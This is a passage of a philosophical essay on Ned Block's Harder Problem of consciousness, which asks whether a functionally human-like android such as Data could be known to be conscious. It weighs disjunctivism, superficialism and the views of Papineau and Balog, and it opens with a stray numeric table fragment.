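| 1 | 1 | 1 |
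| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 |

Data and the person both say that stronger lights are brighter, but Data does not obey the power law. His failure is evidence that he does not experience brightness if the power law is a law of consciousness, but not if it only describes how human nerves respond. To decide between these, it would help to know whether a being can be conscious without obeying the law. Data would be an excellent test case, but only if we already knew whether he was conscious. Block concludes that we cannot settle either question without settling the other.

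The psychologist Roger Shepard argued in unpublished lectures that we should expect the power law in any creature that evolved naturally. Even if he was right, an engineer could build a conscious creature that did not obey it. If Data did obey the law, that would not show that he is conscious, because a zombie might obey some of the laws of consciousness but not enough of them, or not the right ones.

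Block says that as long as Data does not share all our laws, there will be room for rational doubt about whether the shared ones are decisive. This is true but does not establish his premise, because a ground of rational belief, as he defines it, is weaker than certainty and can leave some doubt. He also needs the claim that the doubt would always be too great for knowledge. The power law supports this claim because we have no idea whether it belongs to consciousness itself. The claim would be harder to defend if scientists had a well-supported theory of which laws do.

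### Searle's causal powers

John Searle thought we could investigate the matter empirically. In his Chinese Room argument, he imagined following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that he could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. He concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding or consciousness, and that a machine would also have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. As Block quotes him, Searle thought it evident that water pipes and toilet paper lack those powers, but called this an empirical claim. He also thought we could test whether repairs to a damaged brain duplicated them.

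Block asks how we would find out whether something made of beer cans, another of Searle's examples, was conscious. Searle suggested in conversation that if he were the device, he would know from his own point of view. Block replies that this does not make the question testable in any ordinary sense, even if Searle is right.

Testing a repair to a damaged brain poses the same difficulty as replacing N with a silicon device. A patient could say that her sight had returned whether or not the device had the special powers that Searle believed were necessary for experience.

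Searle and Block agree that the answer depends on what the world is like and not on the meaning of words. A question can be empirical in that sense even if nobody knows how to test the possible answers. Block's own view is close to Searle's, and he acknowledges that the problem of applying it to Data threatens his view as much as Searle's.

### Looking for a natural kind

Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, proposes a more detailed method for investigating whether people ever have an experience whose content is not available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Block calls this availability access consciousness. Shea wants to study experience as a natural kind, a property that explains why certain other features occur together and lets us predict them in new cases.

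Scientists would start with ordinary signs that a person is having an experience, such as the ability to report what they see, press a button to distinguish it from something else, use it in planning, or remember it later. They would then look for other features that accompany these signs. In one kind of experiment, people hear a tone and receive a puff of air to the eye, and eventually blink at the tone alone. If the puff comes while the tone is still sounding, people can learn to do this without being able to report the connection, but if it comes shortly after the tone has stopped, learning seems to depend on being able to report it. The results of such tests, along with brain measurements, might form a cluster that leads scientists to an underlying kind.

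The results could overrule the signs that scientists started with. Biologists first identified genes by patterns of inheritance, but once they had discovered DNA they could identify genes that did not follow those patterns. Shea gives an invented set of figures to show that this is coherent for experience too. Call the original sign A, and let T be a new test that scientists discovered by studying cases with A. In his example:

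- A is present in 39.6% of all cases. The subject has the experience in 35.1%, so A is right about 89% of the time.
- In 1% of all cases, A is present but the subject fails T. The subject lacks the experience in 0.9%, so in these cases A is wrong 90% of the time.

A can therefore be a good sign in general but a bad one when a subject fails T. In Data's case, A would be his reports, and T might be a test for some process in the human brain. Perhaps we could learn enough from humans to conclude that we should not believe Data when he says he is in pain.

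But this assumes that the brain process is what matters, and not some functional property that occurs with it in humans. Shea's method is good at separating properties that sometimes occur apart. Shea says that if experience and availability always occur together in us, then whether experience is availability or the realizer of availability is not a straightforwardly empirical question. We need to answer that question to know whether Data is conscious, because information is widely available in him too, but he lacks our realizer.

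Shea considers a sceptic who wants to know only whether having a certain property would feel like this, and does not care which natural kind our ordinary tests pick out. He answers that our ordinary concept of experience does not work this way, and should not. He adds that scientists could study what prompts people to apply a phenomenal concept to their own experience. This might help separate experience from availability in humans, but it would not separate two states that always occur together in people.

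Block gives another reason why such a method might not settle Data's case. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. We would conclude that the liquid was not water. But if we discovered that Martians' feelings had a different physical basis from ours, we would not conclude that they were not feelings. For a phenomenal realist, anything that feels like something is an experience, whatever its physical basis. Shea's method might therefore show that Data lacks the natural kind that underlies human experience without showing that he feels nothing.

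The method at least gives us something to look for, which counts against Block's premise if we apply that premise to androids in general. If an android could learn to blink at the tone under just the conditions in which we can, and passed dozens of similar tests that its designers had never heard of, we would have a further reason to think it conscious. If the match went deep enough, some people might count it as a ground. Data cannot provide this evidence, because he is by definition a merely superficial isomorph. We cannot tell whether he is conscious partly because his description leaves out so much of what we might have used to decide.

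### How this differs from doubting other people

Someone may object that we can't be certain about our neighbours' feelings either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes the usual problem of other minds as how I know, or can justify believing, that other beings have thoughts and feelings. Block assumes we know that other humans have them, so he has to explain why the same justification does not cover Data. He draws on Sober's *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000).

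I know that when I wince after an injury, it is usually because I am in pain. The standard objection to concluding the same about you is that I am generalising from a single case. Yet it seems sensible to infer from my own navel that you have one, though it would be silly to infer from my purple bow tie that you own one too. Sober argues that such inferences depend on whether your characteristics and mine are correlated, not on the size of the sample. Our characteristics will be correlated if they have a suitable common cause.

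For humans, common ancestry can provide one. Let M be pain, and let A be some other mechanism that would also make a person wince. Suppose that our remote ancestors did not wince and had neither M nor A. If you and I both have M, it need only have evolved once, before our family lines separated. If I have M and you have A, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists often prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes. Sober justifies this preference here by assuming that descendants' traits are positively correlated with their ancestors' and that lineages evolve independently once they separate. Provided no outcome is certain or impossible, it follows that:

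Pr(I have M | you have M) > Pr(I have M | you have A)

My pain is therefore evidence that you feel pain too, although we cannot tell from the inequality how strong this evidence is.

This reasoning gives much less support if we know that two beings produce the same behaviour with different neural machinery. Evolution must then have produced two kinds of machinery whether or not both give rise to pain, so supposing that only one does requires no extra changes. Sober thinks we have no justification for generalising from ourselves to creatures from another planet, which share no ancestors with us. He says the same is arguably true of computers. Building a computer to behave as we do doesn't give us reason to think that its mechanisms resemble ours.

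Data shares no ancestors with us, and we know that his brain works differently, so we cannot justify ascribing feelings to him as we do to a neighbour. This leaves open whether Data feels anything, which fits Block's claim that a different makeup is not a ground for denying consciousness. Block adds that even if Data's behaviour and ours have physically different causes, consciousness itself could still be their common cause, with more than one physical basis or with none.

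Sober allows that we might infer the mental states of extraterrestrials or computers from their behaviour alone, without relying on our own case. This may work for beliefs and desires, but phenomenal realists will find it harder to do for feelings, because they think each of us understands what a feeling is by having feelings.

Balog distinguishes the two problems in another way. Other humans share with me every neural and functional state that could turn out to be pain, so I can conclude that they feel pain without knowing which of those states it is. Data shares only some of them, so I would need to know which state pain is before I could tell whether he feels it.

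Stephen White raised a related doubt about creatures whose brains work on the same principles as ours but whose DNA is different. Block thinks science could settle this doubt for anyone who is not a sceptic. We might engineer a virus that replaced the DNA in an adult's cells and find no noticeable effect on the person's consciousness. Or we might learn why a certain oscillation is the basis of human experience and find that changes in DNA do not affect the oscillation. Both tests would rely on brain mechanisms that the creature shares with us, and Data has none of these.

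## What consciousness would be if an isomorph had it

Suppose that Data is conscious, although nobody can tell. If physicalism is also true, he and we must share a physical property that makes us all conscious. Block uses "physical" broadly, to include biology and functional organization. The shared property can't be one of our brain mechanisms, because Data is defined as having none of them. Block considers two other candidates in detail. According to disjunctivism, consciousness is the property of having either our physical realizer or Data's. According to superficialism, it is the functional organization that common sense ascribes to us and that we share with him. Block thinks that either view could be true, but that we have no idea what would give us good reason to believe it. His argument starts from how scientists justify claims that one thing is identical to another.

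### Why ice floats

Water contracts as it cools, but a few degrees above freezing it begins to expand, and ice floats on it. This happens because the oxygen atom in each H2O molecule forms bonds with hydrogen atoms in neighbouring molecules. In warm water, the molecules move too fast for many of these bonds to last. As the water cools, more bonds form, and at first the molecules pack together more tightly. Eventually they form an open lattice, less dense than the liquid, in which each oxygen atom is attached to four hydrogen atoms.

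For this to explain why ice floats, water must be H2O and freezing must be the formation of the lattice. If H2O merely accompanied water, and the formation of the lattice merely accompanied freezing, chemists would have explained why something that accompanies ice floats on something that accompanies water, but not why ice floats on water. Block concludes that we should accept an identity if it gives us explanations we would otherwise lack, without taking away any we have or raising new puzzles. This is a form of inference to the best explanation.

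Jaegwon Kim suggested a simpler way to justify identities between substances, by pointing out that water and H2O are always in the same place at the same time. But the air above a glass of water contains H2O molecules that have just left the glass or are about to enter it. We can say there is water in that air only if we already accept that those molecules are bits of water. Block therefore thinks we accept the shared location and the identity together, as parts of one explanation.

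Kim later objected that identities explain nothing and are only "rewrite rules". On his view, once chemists have explained why the lattice floats, the identity merely lets us repeat their explanation in everyday words. Block replies that Kim is right in one sense of "explain", but that in another sense someone could explain why the lattice floats without explaining why ice does. He adds that scientists also rely on identities within science. Physicists first understood entropy as, roughly, the energy in a system that is not available to do work. Ludwig Boltzmann showed that it is a measure of how many ways the system's particles can be arranged without changing the total energy. Everyone treats these as one quantity rather than two that happen to go together.

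An identity could do the same for human pain. If pain is a certain oscillation in the brain, we can explain why a drug that stops the oscillation also stops the pain. We could not learn from the identity what Data's pain is, because he has no such oscillation.

### Either our state or his

In the earlier example, a disjunctivist says that pain is the property of being in either our brain state B₁ or Data's chip state C₁. Block points out that anyone arguing for this as the best explanation must first decide whether Data is conscious, since otherwise they would have no reason to include C₁.

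Jakob Hohwy objects in *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience* (2004) that Block's reasoning begs the question, because finding the best explanation can be a way of discovering that a being is conscious. Astronomers used this kind of reasoning when they inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But they had no other good explanation of those irregularities, whereas Data's circuits seem to explain everything he says and does. For Hohwy's proposal to work, there must be some fact about Data that we could explain better by supposing he has feelings.

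Even if we knew that Data was conscious, Block thinks we would lack a good argument for disjunctivism. He compares the case with glass. Molten glass hardens without forming a lattice, and very pure water can harden in a similar way if it cools fast enough. Because hardening this way is fundamentally different from forming a lattice, we prefer separate identities for freezing and the hardening of glass, though we could say that freezing is either process and that glass therefore freezes. Our realizers and Data's are also fundamentally different, so by the same standard we should say that human pain is B₁ and Data's pain is C₁.

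The comparison shows that a disjunctive identity would be unusual, but the usual alternative, a separate identity for each case, does little to help a phenomenal realist. Separating freezing from the hardening of glass leaves no important similarity between them unexplained. But if Data's pain feels like ours, separate identities fail to explain the similarity we wanted to understand.

People do accept one disjunctive identity, that jade is either jadeite or nephrite. Block replies that jade is a merely nominal category, whose members belong together only because we apply one word to them, so we don't need the identity to explain anything. But phenomenal realists think two pains share a real similarity, so they expect an explanation of it.

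Disjunctivism also rules out questions that phenomenal realists want to ask. If pain just is being in B₁ or C₁, asking why C₁ feels like B₁, rather than like something else or nothing, makes no more sense than asking why water is correlated with H2O. Block doubts that a phenomenal realist could have good reason to give up this question. Since physicalism is only a default, the realist might instead turn to a non-physical theory that offers some hope of an answer.

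This objection is weaker on its own than the argument from explanation. An identity between human pain and an oscillation would also rule out a similar question. Block accepts this consequence, and he can because the identity would explain other things. The main weakness of disjunctivism is that it rules out questions but seems to explain nothing.

None of this makes disjunctivism false. Block sees no logical flaw in the idea that a single kind of feeling is identical to a patched-together physical property. Economics already has such properties, since coins, banknotes and bank records can all be money although they have little in common physically. The same strategy can be applied to mental states in general by identifying each state with the disjunction of all its realizers. Jaworski observes in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move* that opponents of reduction are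 confident that this fails, but that their arguments "often leave something to be desired".

### Whether pain is like jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that a property with very different realizers is not a real kind. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found that all are green. They then discover that every piece was jadeite, and none was nephrite, the other mineral called jade. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they have not confirmed that jade is green. With a real kind, such as emerald, examining some cases gives us evidence about the rest.

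If any disjunction could be a kind, laws would be too easy to confirm. Every green emerald fits the claim that everything that is either an emerald or a sapphire is green. If green emeralds confirmed this claim, they would also confirm that sapphires are green. The problem comes from combining things that are too different, not from the word "or", since we can describe emeralds as "African or non-African emeralds" without harm.

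Kim applies this to the claim that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Even if psychologists had confirmed this for humans, it would be true because of how our brains are wired, so we should not expect it to be true of Martians whose brains are wired differently. Kim also holds that a mental state on a given occasion has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. He concludes that there could be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general, which is why he treats pain as a concept and not as a property.

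If common sense includes the link between pain and anxiety, Data has the corresponding link by definition. But, as Kim points out, we have no reason to expect that what psychologists later discover about human pain will also be true of him.

Block allows that Kim might be right about thought, where we could be content with separate sciences for humans and machines. But if a human and a machine both feel pain, Block thinks their similarity is more than verbal and so must have some scientific basis. If a law linked pain to a disjunction, he would sooner accept the disjunction as a real kind than deny that pain is one.

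Kim considered the view that all pains share something because they all hurt. He replied that people who hold this view would reject any reduction of pain to the physical anyway. His reply overlooks physicalists like Block, who think that hurting is a real similarity and that science may find out what it is. Block reports that by 2005 Kim had changed his position and thought that most mental states could be reduced by defining them functionally, but that the felt qualities of experience could not. David had already described Kim's theory as reductionism with "possibly, some dualist leftovers".

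### If pain is only its common-sense role

According to superficialism, Data and we share a property that is less artificial than the one disjunctivism proposes. A third isomorph built from some new material would be conscious according to superficialism but not according to disjunctivism, because it would have neither B₁ nor C₁. Block makes a similar point about sleeping pills. Even if only two chemical structures happened to cause sleep, a pill with a third structure that caused sleep would be dormitive too.

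Superficialists claim to have discovered what pain is, as chemists discovered what water is, so they need the same kind of evidence. Identifying pain with, for example, the property of having some state that damage causes and that causes groaning does seem to explain why injured people are in pain and why they groan.

A role property can be an effect, but it is unclear whether it can cause anything. Block points out that spraying a bicycle lock with liquid nitrogen makes the lock fragile. It is harder to say whether a disposition to say "ouch" causes anyone to say it. Block sets this question aside and grants that superficialism might explain the causes and effects of pain that people know from common sense.

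He then imagines that psychologists discover that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. This effect is not part of the common-sense role of pain, so knowing that someone has a state that makes them groan and worry does not explain why they hear a higher note. To explain that, we would have to look at the brain state that fills the role. Superficialism thus explains groaning by what pain is and the change in pitch by what happens to realize pain in us. Block sees no reason why effects we know about from common sense should have a different kind of explanation from those we don't. The identity creates a new puzzle, which counts against accepting it.

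A superficialist could reply that this is normal for role properties. The structure of a glass may explain both why it breaks easily and how it bends light, but its fragility explains only the breaking. Nobody concludes that fragility is something more than breaking easily. Similarly, the change in pitch could be an effect of B₁ and not of pain itself.

The reply works better for a deflationist. The meaning of "fragile" makes bending light irrelevant to fragility, and a deflationist thinks the meaning of "pain" settles what belongs to pain in the same way. A superficialist cannot appeal to meaning, since they reject the deflationist's analysis. They need evidence that the nature of pain includes nothing beyond what common sense knows about it, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

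Block considers the suggestion that we have our mental concepts because some "mental pipeline" connects us to the real nature of the mind, but we would then have to explain how such a pipeline could exist. A more modest suggestion is that people tend to notice the most important effects of pain first. That could make common sense a rough guide to what pain is, but hardly an exact one. Because common sense changes, Data would no longer fill the common-sense role once everyone had learned about the effect on pitch. That would not make him stop feeling pain, so the superficialist must choose the common sense of a particular time, and it is hard to see what would justify the choice.

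Block says that defenders of superficialism need to find advantages large enough to outweigh the problem raised by the pitch example, though he does not claim that the example refutes their view. That seems fair, because superficialism remains possible but nobody has shown that it explains more than a theory on which pain is B₁.

We could avoid the puzzle by identifying pain with its total role, which includes all its causes and effects, known or unknown. The effect on pitch would then be as much a part of pain as groaning is. Data's chips work differently from our brains, however, so C₁ cannot have all the effects of B₁. The identity would therefore rule out pain in Data without any investigation of whether he feels anything, which Block calls chauvinist and question-begging. A role limited to the discoveries of a complete psychology would exclude Data too. Data's states therefore do not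 fill any role detailed enough to explain the change in pitch.

On Shoemaker's view, as Block describes it, being conscious at all is a functional property, so Data has it. Having a particular experience, such as the way pain feels to us, also depends on what physically realizes the functional role, so Data has none of our particular experiences. He would feel something when he burnt his hand, but not what we feel. This explains how Data could be conscious without sharing our brain states. But consciousness in general would still be a functional role that we share with him, and the view doesn't explain why only the effects known to common sense belong to that role.

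### What two pains have in common

Some philosophers seem able to accept a conscious Data without this trouble. Lewis, for example, would say that pain is the physical state B₁ in us and the physical state C₁ in Data. His method, known as the Canberra Plan, defines a state by its causal role and then looks for whatever fills that role. Block objects in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* that this does not tell us what makes both states pain.

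He says that one fact "grounds" another when it makes the other true. For instance, the existence of Socrates grounds the existence of the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, but the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round. Grounding is therefore more than two things always occurring together.

Block uses this notion to distinguish two kinds of physicalism. Ontological physicalism says that nothing immaterial exists. Metaphysical physicalism says that whenever two experiences are alike, some physical likeness grounds their similarity. Either could be true without the other. If Data is entirely material, he is compatible with ontological physicalism, whatever he feels. But if his pain feels like ours and no physical likeness grounds that similarity, metaphysical physicalism is false.

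Chalmers and others often state physicalism as the claim that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. A conscious Data would not violate this, because he would differ from us physically without differing in experience. Block draws an analogy with wrong actions. Two physically identical actions in physically identical circumstances cannot differ in whether they are wrong, but it does not follow that all wrong actions share a physical property that makes them wrong.

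Block agrees with Kim that the shared property could be abstract, so that humans and octopuses might have the same physical basis for pain, as wood and metal can have the same temperature. Data is described as lacking even this kind of similarity to us, so Block says that supposing Data to be conscious in the way we are leads "immediately to metaphysical dualism". This goes further than his earlier paper, which left disjunctivism and superficialism open. The dualist conclusion follows only if neither a disjunction nor the common-sense role can ground a shared feeling. Block argues that the disjunction would explain nothing and that sharing the role seems a merely nominal similarity, but he again admits that he has not shown superficialism to be false. The safer conclusion is that a conscious Data would force us to choose between this kind of dualism and a physicalism that we have no good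 reason to believe.

### The Harder Problem

It might seem that physicalism simply implies that Data feels nothing. That would be true if physicalism required a deep, unitary physical property that all conscious beings and nothing else had. But disjunctivism and superficialism are also forms of physicalism, and Data could be conscious if either were true. A naturalist who is also a phenomenal realist therefore faces two difficulties, which together make up what Block calls the Harder Problem:

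1. Physicalism is the default view, but we have no idea how we could find out whether it is true. We cannot tell whether Data is conscious. Even if we decided that he was, we would have to choose between dualism and a form of physicalism that we have no idea how to support.
2. If we ignore disjunctivism and superficialism, our background knowledge supports the view that Data is not conscious. Block calls this the "subjective default". Yet whether Data is conscious remains an open question.

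The second difficulty is a lack of evidence rather than a contradiction. It is natural to ignore disjunctivism and superficialism because we have no evidence for them, but we have no evidence against them either, and nobody knows how to investigate them. A conclusion that depends on ignoring them should therefore not be treated as settled.

Many critics have asked why the mere possibility of a conscious Data should trouble physicalists. We can imagine an object with mass travelling faster than light, but this does not threaten the theory of relativity. If the theory is true, there are no such objects. Similarly, the critics say, if physicalism is true, there is no conscious Data.

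Block replies that relativity gives us reason to think nothing with mass could travel faster than light, whereas physicalism gives us no reason to think Data could not exist or could not be conscious. A critic could make the cases more alike by insisting that physicalism requires a unitary physical property. But our evidence for physicalism comes from humans and other animals, and it is doubtful that it supports such a strong claim about every possible conscious being.

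Martine Nida-Rümelin raised a different worry, about the argument's logic. She reconstructed part of the argument roughly as follows. Suppose physicalism requires a deep unitary property common to all conscious beings. Then if Data is conscious, physicalism is false. We have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, so we have no idea how to find out whether physicalism is false.

Block agrees that this reasoning is invalid. If Plum committed a murder, the butler did not. We may be unable to find out whether Plum did it, but we could still clear the butler by finding that he was abroad at the time. Similarly, we might find evidence against physicalism that had nothing to do with Data. An unknowable claim can also imply something we already know. If we can never know how many coins Caesar had on him, we cannot know that the claim "Caesar had nine coins on him and ice floats" is true.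 But that claim implies that ice floats, which we do know.

Block doubts that his own argument has this form, and says it would fail if someone showed that it did. He can avoid the fallacy by relying on the particular reasons why we could not support disjunctivism or superficialism. But then his claim that we have no idea how to find out whether physicalism is true also depends on there being no good evidence about physicalism from elsewhere. He thinks the standard arguments against physicalism fail, but someone who finds one of them convincing has a reason to reject physicalism without considering Data.

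### Ways out

Block does not argue for any particular response to the Harder Problem. One option is to live with it. It is uncomfortable but not paradoxical to presume that physicalism is true while having no idea how to confirm it, and perhaps consciousness is unusual in this respect. We might also come to understand human consciousness well enough to develop a theory that applies to every creature, whatever its physical makeup, although Block has no idea how we could do this.

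A naturalist could instead treat the problem as a reason to believe disjunctivism or superficialism. Data could then be conscious without any need for dualism. Block says that this would slightly debase naturalism, because the naturalist would be accepting an identity to remove a philosophical difficulty, whereas we accept that water is H2O because of what that identity explains about the world.

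Others may prefer to restrict phenomenal realism. On what Shoemaker calls the Frege-Schlick view, we can meaningfully compare experiences only within one person's life. I can ask whether this headache feels like yesterday's, but not whether it feels like yours. This removes the question of whether Data's pain feels like ours, but it also removes the same question about our neighbours. A weaker restriction allows comparisons between people whose experiences have the same physical basis. For other comparisons, either there is no fact about whether the experiences are alike or many claims that they are alike are false. On this view, either Data is not conscious or there is no fact about whether he is.

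Deflationists would give up phenomenal realism, and dualists would give up the presumption that consciousness is physical. Block expects naturalists to resist dualism, but he admits that the alternatives offer them little comfort. Daniel Dennett has often accused phenomenal realists of secretly being dualists, and Block concedes there is a little truth in the charge.

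## Whether there is a definite answer and what depends on it

Block thinks nobody can tell whether Data is conscious, but he does not conclude that the question has no answer. Hartry Field and David Papineau, who both commented on an earlier version of Block's paper, suggested that it may have none. We learned to use the word "conscious" among beings in whom a certain causal role and a certain realizer always occur together. Data has the role but not the realizer, and perhaps nothing in our use of the word settles which of the two it stands for.

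Suppose explorers on another planet find a plant whose trunk resembles wood in some ways but not in others. They could learn everything about the trunk and still have to decide whether to call it "wood". Whatever they decided, they would not have overlooked a fact. On this view, once we know how Data's states work, we have to make the same sort of decision about whether to call him conscious.

### Two properties that always go together

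In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau supports this view by considering how scientists could discover what pain is. They would have to start from people's reports and look for a physical or functional property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it.

Like Balog, Papineau expects this method to eliminate many candidates but leave more than one. Its results can be surprising. For example, some people who take morphine for pain say they still feel the pain, although it no longer agitates them.

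Suppose a physical property P passes every test. P gives the brain an organization, S, that we can describe without mentioning what the brain is made of. If humans never have S without P, then S passes every test too. There will be several properties like S, because we can describe the brain's organization at the level of cells, at the level of computations, and at levels in between.

Papineau then imagines a "silicon doppelganger" that has S but not P. A pinprick hurts the doppelganger if pain is S but not if pain is P. Asking the doppelganger will not settle which is true, because S makes it say "I am in pain" in either case.

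The same problem could arise among humans. Papineau imagines that men's and women's brains process pain by the same computations but with different arrangements of neurons. Women could then trust one another's reports of pain, because they would share every candidate property, but they could not take men's reports at face value, since men might be referring to a different state. Most women would probably still believe that men feel pain, which suggests that we do not treat every difference in realizer as a serious reason for doubt. However, Data's realizers differ from ours far more than men's would differ from women's in this case.

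There are further candidates on some theories of experience, on which what you experience depends partly on your past dealings with your surroundings. A being that formed by chance in a swamp and was exactly like you inside would have no such past. It would still describe its experiences just as you do, whether or not those theories were true.

Papineau concludes that our concept of pain is vague, rather than that there is an undiscoverable fact about what the doppelganger feels. He thinks we form the concept by, in effect, quoting one of our own experiences, and every experience we could quote has both P and S. He says the same about our concept of consciousness in general, so there may be no fact about whether the doppelganger feels anything at all. Times Higher Education's *No way into Moggy's mind*, a review of his 2002 book, reports that he compares this to the vagueness of whether he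 is bald. On his view, even an omniscient God could not decide whether a cat or a silicon doppelganger is conscious.

The argument is weaker for Data than for the doppelganger, because Data shares only our common-sense organization. That organization remains a candidate for what "pain" refers to only if it is present whenever people report pain. But it includes being bothered by the pain, and the patients on morphine report pain that no longer bothers them. If such cases eliminated every property that Data shares with us, "pain" would definitely not apply to him. A defender of the common-sense role could reply that pain only usually fills the role, or that part of the role is enough. Unless a reply of this kind succeeds, Papineau's argument does not show that Data's case is indeterminate.

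### Whale oil and heavy water

Block agrees that consciousness can have borderline cases, and that a fish or Data might be one. But he denies that our inability to find out whether Data is conscious makes Data a borderline case. The comparison with wood assumes that "conscious" first applies to a deep physical property of human beings, and that we then have to decide whether to extend the word to other cases. If superficialism or disjunctivism is true, the word already stands for something Data has, so we have no such decision to make.

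This reply does not fully answer Papineau. He asks what could make the word stand for a deep physical property rather than a functional one, and he does not assume that it stands for the physical one. Saying that it might stand for the functional one does not answer his question.

Block's other reply is about trying to remove the indeterminacy by choosing a meaning. He imagines an Arctic people who have a word for the whale oil they use every day and then come across a petroleum product that looks and works the same but differs chemically. Their word applies to the product if the word covers anything with the right appearance and uses, but not if it names a chemical kind. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that their use of the word may never have settled which of these it means. They can avoid the problem by introducing a new term, "oily stuff", for anything that looks like oil and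 does its job. The new product is oily stuff by that definition, so no question remains about whether the term applies.

Heavy water is a similar case. Its molecules contain a heavier form of hydrogen, and our use of "water" does not settle whether it is a kind of water. We can settle the question by deciding to use the word broadly or narrowly.

Block argues that no such decision would settle the question about consciousness. If we coin the word "consciousish" and stipulate that two states can be alike in this respect whatever their hidden scientific nature, we can still ask how to find out whether Data's present state is like ours in this respect. If we stipulate instead that only states with our physical nature are consciousish, Data's states are not consciousish, but we can still ask whether they feel the way ours do. Similarly, if we used "Tuesdayconsciousness" for consciousness that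 occurs on Tuesdays, we could still ask whether it feels the same as consciousness on Thursdays.

The reply depends on "feels the same" having a definite meaning when we apply it to Data. Papineau could say that "feels" is vague in the same way as "conscious", and that the question remains only because we stipulated the meaning of one word and then asked it again using the other. Similarly, if we stipulate that a man with fewer than a thousand hairs is bald, we can still ask whether a man with nine hundred is thin on top. That question may have no definite answer, even if we know everything about the man's hair.

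Block assumes phenomenal realism, so he thinks each of us understands the question about Data from our own case. I know how my pain feels, and I am asking whether anything feels that way to Data. But my having pain may not be enough to determine what it would take for a being so different from me to have it too.

### Balog's Hardest Problem

Balog believes that there is a fact about whether other beings share our feelings, but she thinks physicalists need to explain how there can be one. She calls this the Hardest Problem. It concerns what our concepts refer to, whereas the Harder Problem, as she presents it, concerns what we can know about other beings. In her example of the neural state N and the functional states F₁ and F₂, which beings can have the experience depends on which of the three our concept of it refers to:

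| What the concept refers to | Humans | Fish | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Can have the experience | Cannot | Cannot |
| F₁ | Can have the experience | Can | Cannot |
| F₂ | Can have the experience | Can | Can |

A phenomenal concept has no description that could distinguish N from F₂. Its causal connections do not seem to distinguish them either, because anything in a human brain that responds to N also responds to something in F₂. I can use my own experience as a sample, but it is a sample of all three states.

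Any sample belongs to several kinds, as an experience of crimson is also an experience of red. Balog suggests that we store a template of an experience and are disposed to count some later experiences as similar enough to it. This could explain why a concept covers all reddish experiences and not just crimson ones. But it could not explain why the concept refers to N rather than F₂, because no human has one without the other. Dualists avoid the problem because they can say the concept refers to a single non-physical property.

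Balog argues that the indeterminacy Papineau believes in would be unlike any we know. People used "heat" for both temperature and the total energy of an object's moving molecules until scientists replaced the concept with two more precise ones. We couldn't divide the phenomenal concept of pain this way, because we can distinguish N from F₂ only by physical or functional descriptions. The indeterminacy would also differ from the kind W. V. Quine argued for, in which "rabbit" could equally well refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. "There is a rabbit" has the same truth value on either reading, but "This monkey is having a reddish experience" might be true if we mean a functional state and false if we mean a neural one.

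Balog also contrasts Papineau's view with the vagueness of colour words. Some shades lie between red and orange, but others are definitely red. She argues that no experience is definitely a case of one property, neural or functional, rather than the other. Papineau could answer that human pains are definite cases of pain because they have both properties, and that only beings with just one of them are borderline. These contrasts suggest that the indeterminacy would be unusual but do not show it is impossible.

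Balog's main objection starts from Papineau's claim that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does, however that is". He thinks it is indeterminate only whether this feeling is similar enough to human pain for the word "pain" to cover it. Balog replies that if the doppelganger's experience is definite, so is ours. Pain is then a definite property, and since N and F₂ are different, it can be at most one of them. The concept of pain therefore cannot refer indeterminately to both. To avoid this conclusion, Papineau would have to deny that there are definite feelings, which is hard for anyone in pain to accept.

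Papineau cannot hold both that the doppelganger definitely feels some way and that there may be no fact about whether it feels anything. But he could withdraw the first claim and say that the doppelganger definitely has S and definitely lacks P, and that there is no further fact about its experience. Human pain would still be real, because we have both properties. This position is consistent, but it implies that there could be a being for which there is no fact about whether it is in agony.

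Balog's own solution relies on her view that a phenomenal concept contains an instance of the experience it refers to. She holds that we can attend in introspection only to phenomenal states, so only they can become parts of such concepts. If pain is N, I attend to N and my concept refers to it, and the same holds for F₂ if pain is F₂. My concept therefore refers to the right state, although someone examining my brain from outside could not tell which state it is. Balog thinks the problem seems insoluble only because we look for the answer from outside, when we know experiences as experiences only by having them.

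The solution assumes that pain is either N or F₂, which Papineau doubts. He can agree that if pain is N, then the concept of pain refers to N, but this does not explain what makes pain one state rather than the other.

Attention raises another difficulty. Since N realizes F₂, a single event in my brain has both properties. Balog needs attention to pick out one property and not the other, but a physical process that responds to the event seems to respond to both.

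Balog accepts that if physicalism is true, physical facts about the brain must determine what the concept refers to. She adds that we could not see from those facts why it refers to N rather than F₂, just as we cannot see why a brain state feels the way it does. She may be right, and a definite answer could then be compatible with physicalism, but she has not identified the physical facts that would make it definite.

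Even if Balog's solution succeeds, we cannot find out whether Data is conscious. He might also lack the experience even if our concept refers to F₂. Balog notes that philosophers usually look for functional states deeper than the superficial roles associated with experiences. A robot in such a state would share more with us than Data does.

### How deep the difference goes

Geoffrey Lee (2012) argues in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* that physicalists who reduce consciousness to something non-mental should give up the common belief that the difference between beings with and without experiences is among the deepest in nature. If dualism is true, experience is a basic part of the world, so its importance is easy to understand. But if being conscious consists in having a complicated physical or functional property, there are other properties of much the same kind,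 and Lee thinks some of them could be about as significant.

Lee calls this view deflationary pluralism. It differs from the deflationism discussed so far because someone can accept it and still believe that no armchair analysis of consciousness is possible. He argues that reductive physicalists should judge a property's significance from the bottom up, which seems to mean starting from the more basic facts it consists in rather than from how important it seems to us. We would then find no single deep division between conscious beings and everything else.

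Suppose, for example, that pain is the human brain state B₁ and that Data feels nothing when he is in C₁. C₁ still makes him worry, call for help and try to avoid further damage. If Lee is right, C₁ could be as significant in Data's life as pain is in ours, even though Data is not conscious.

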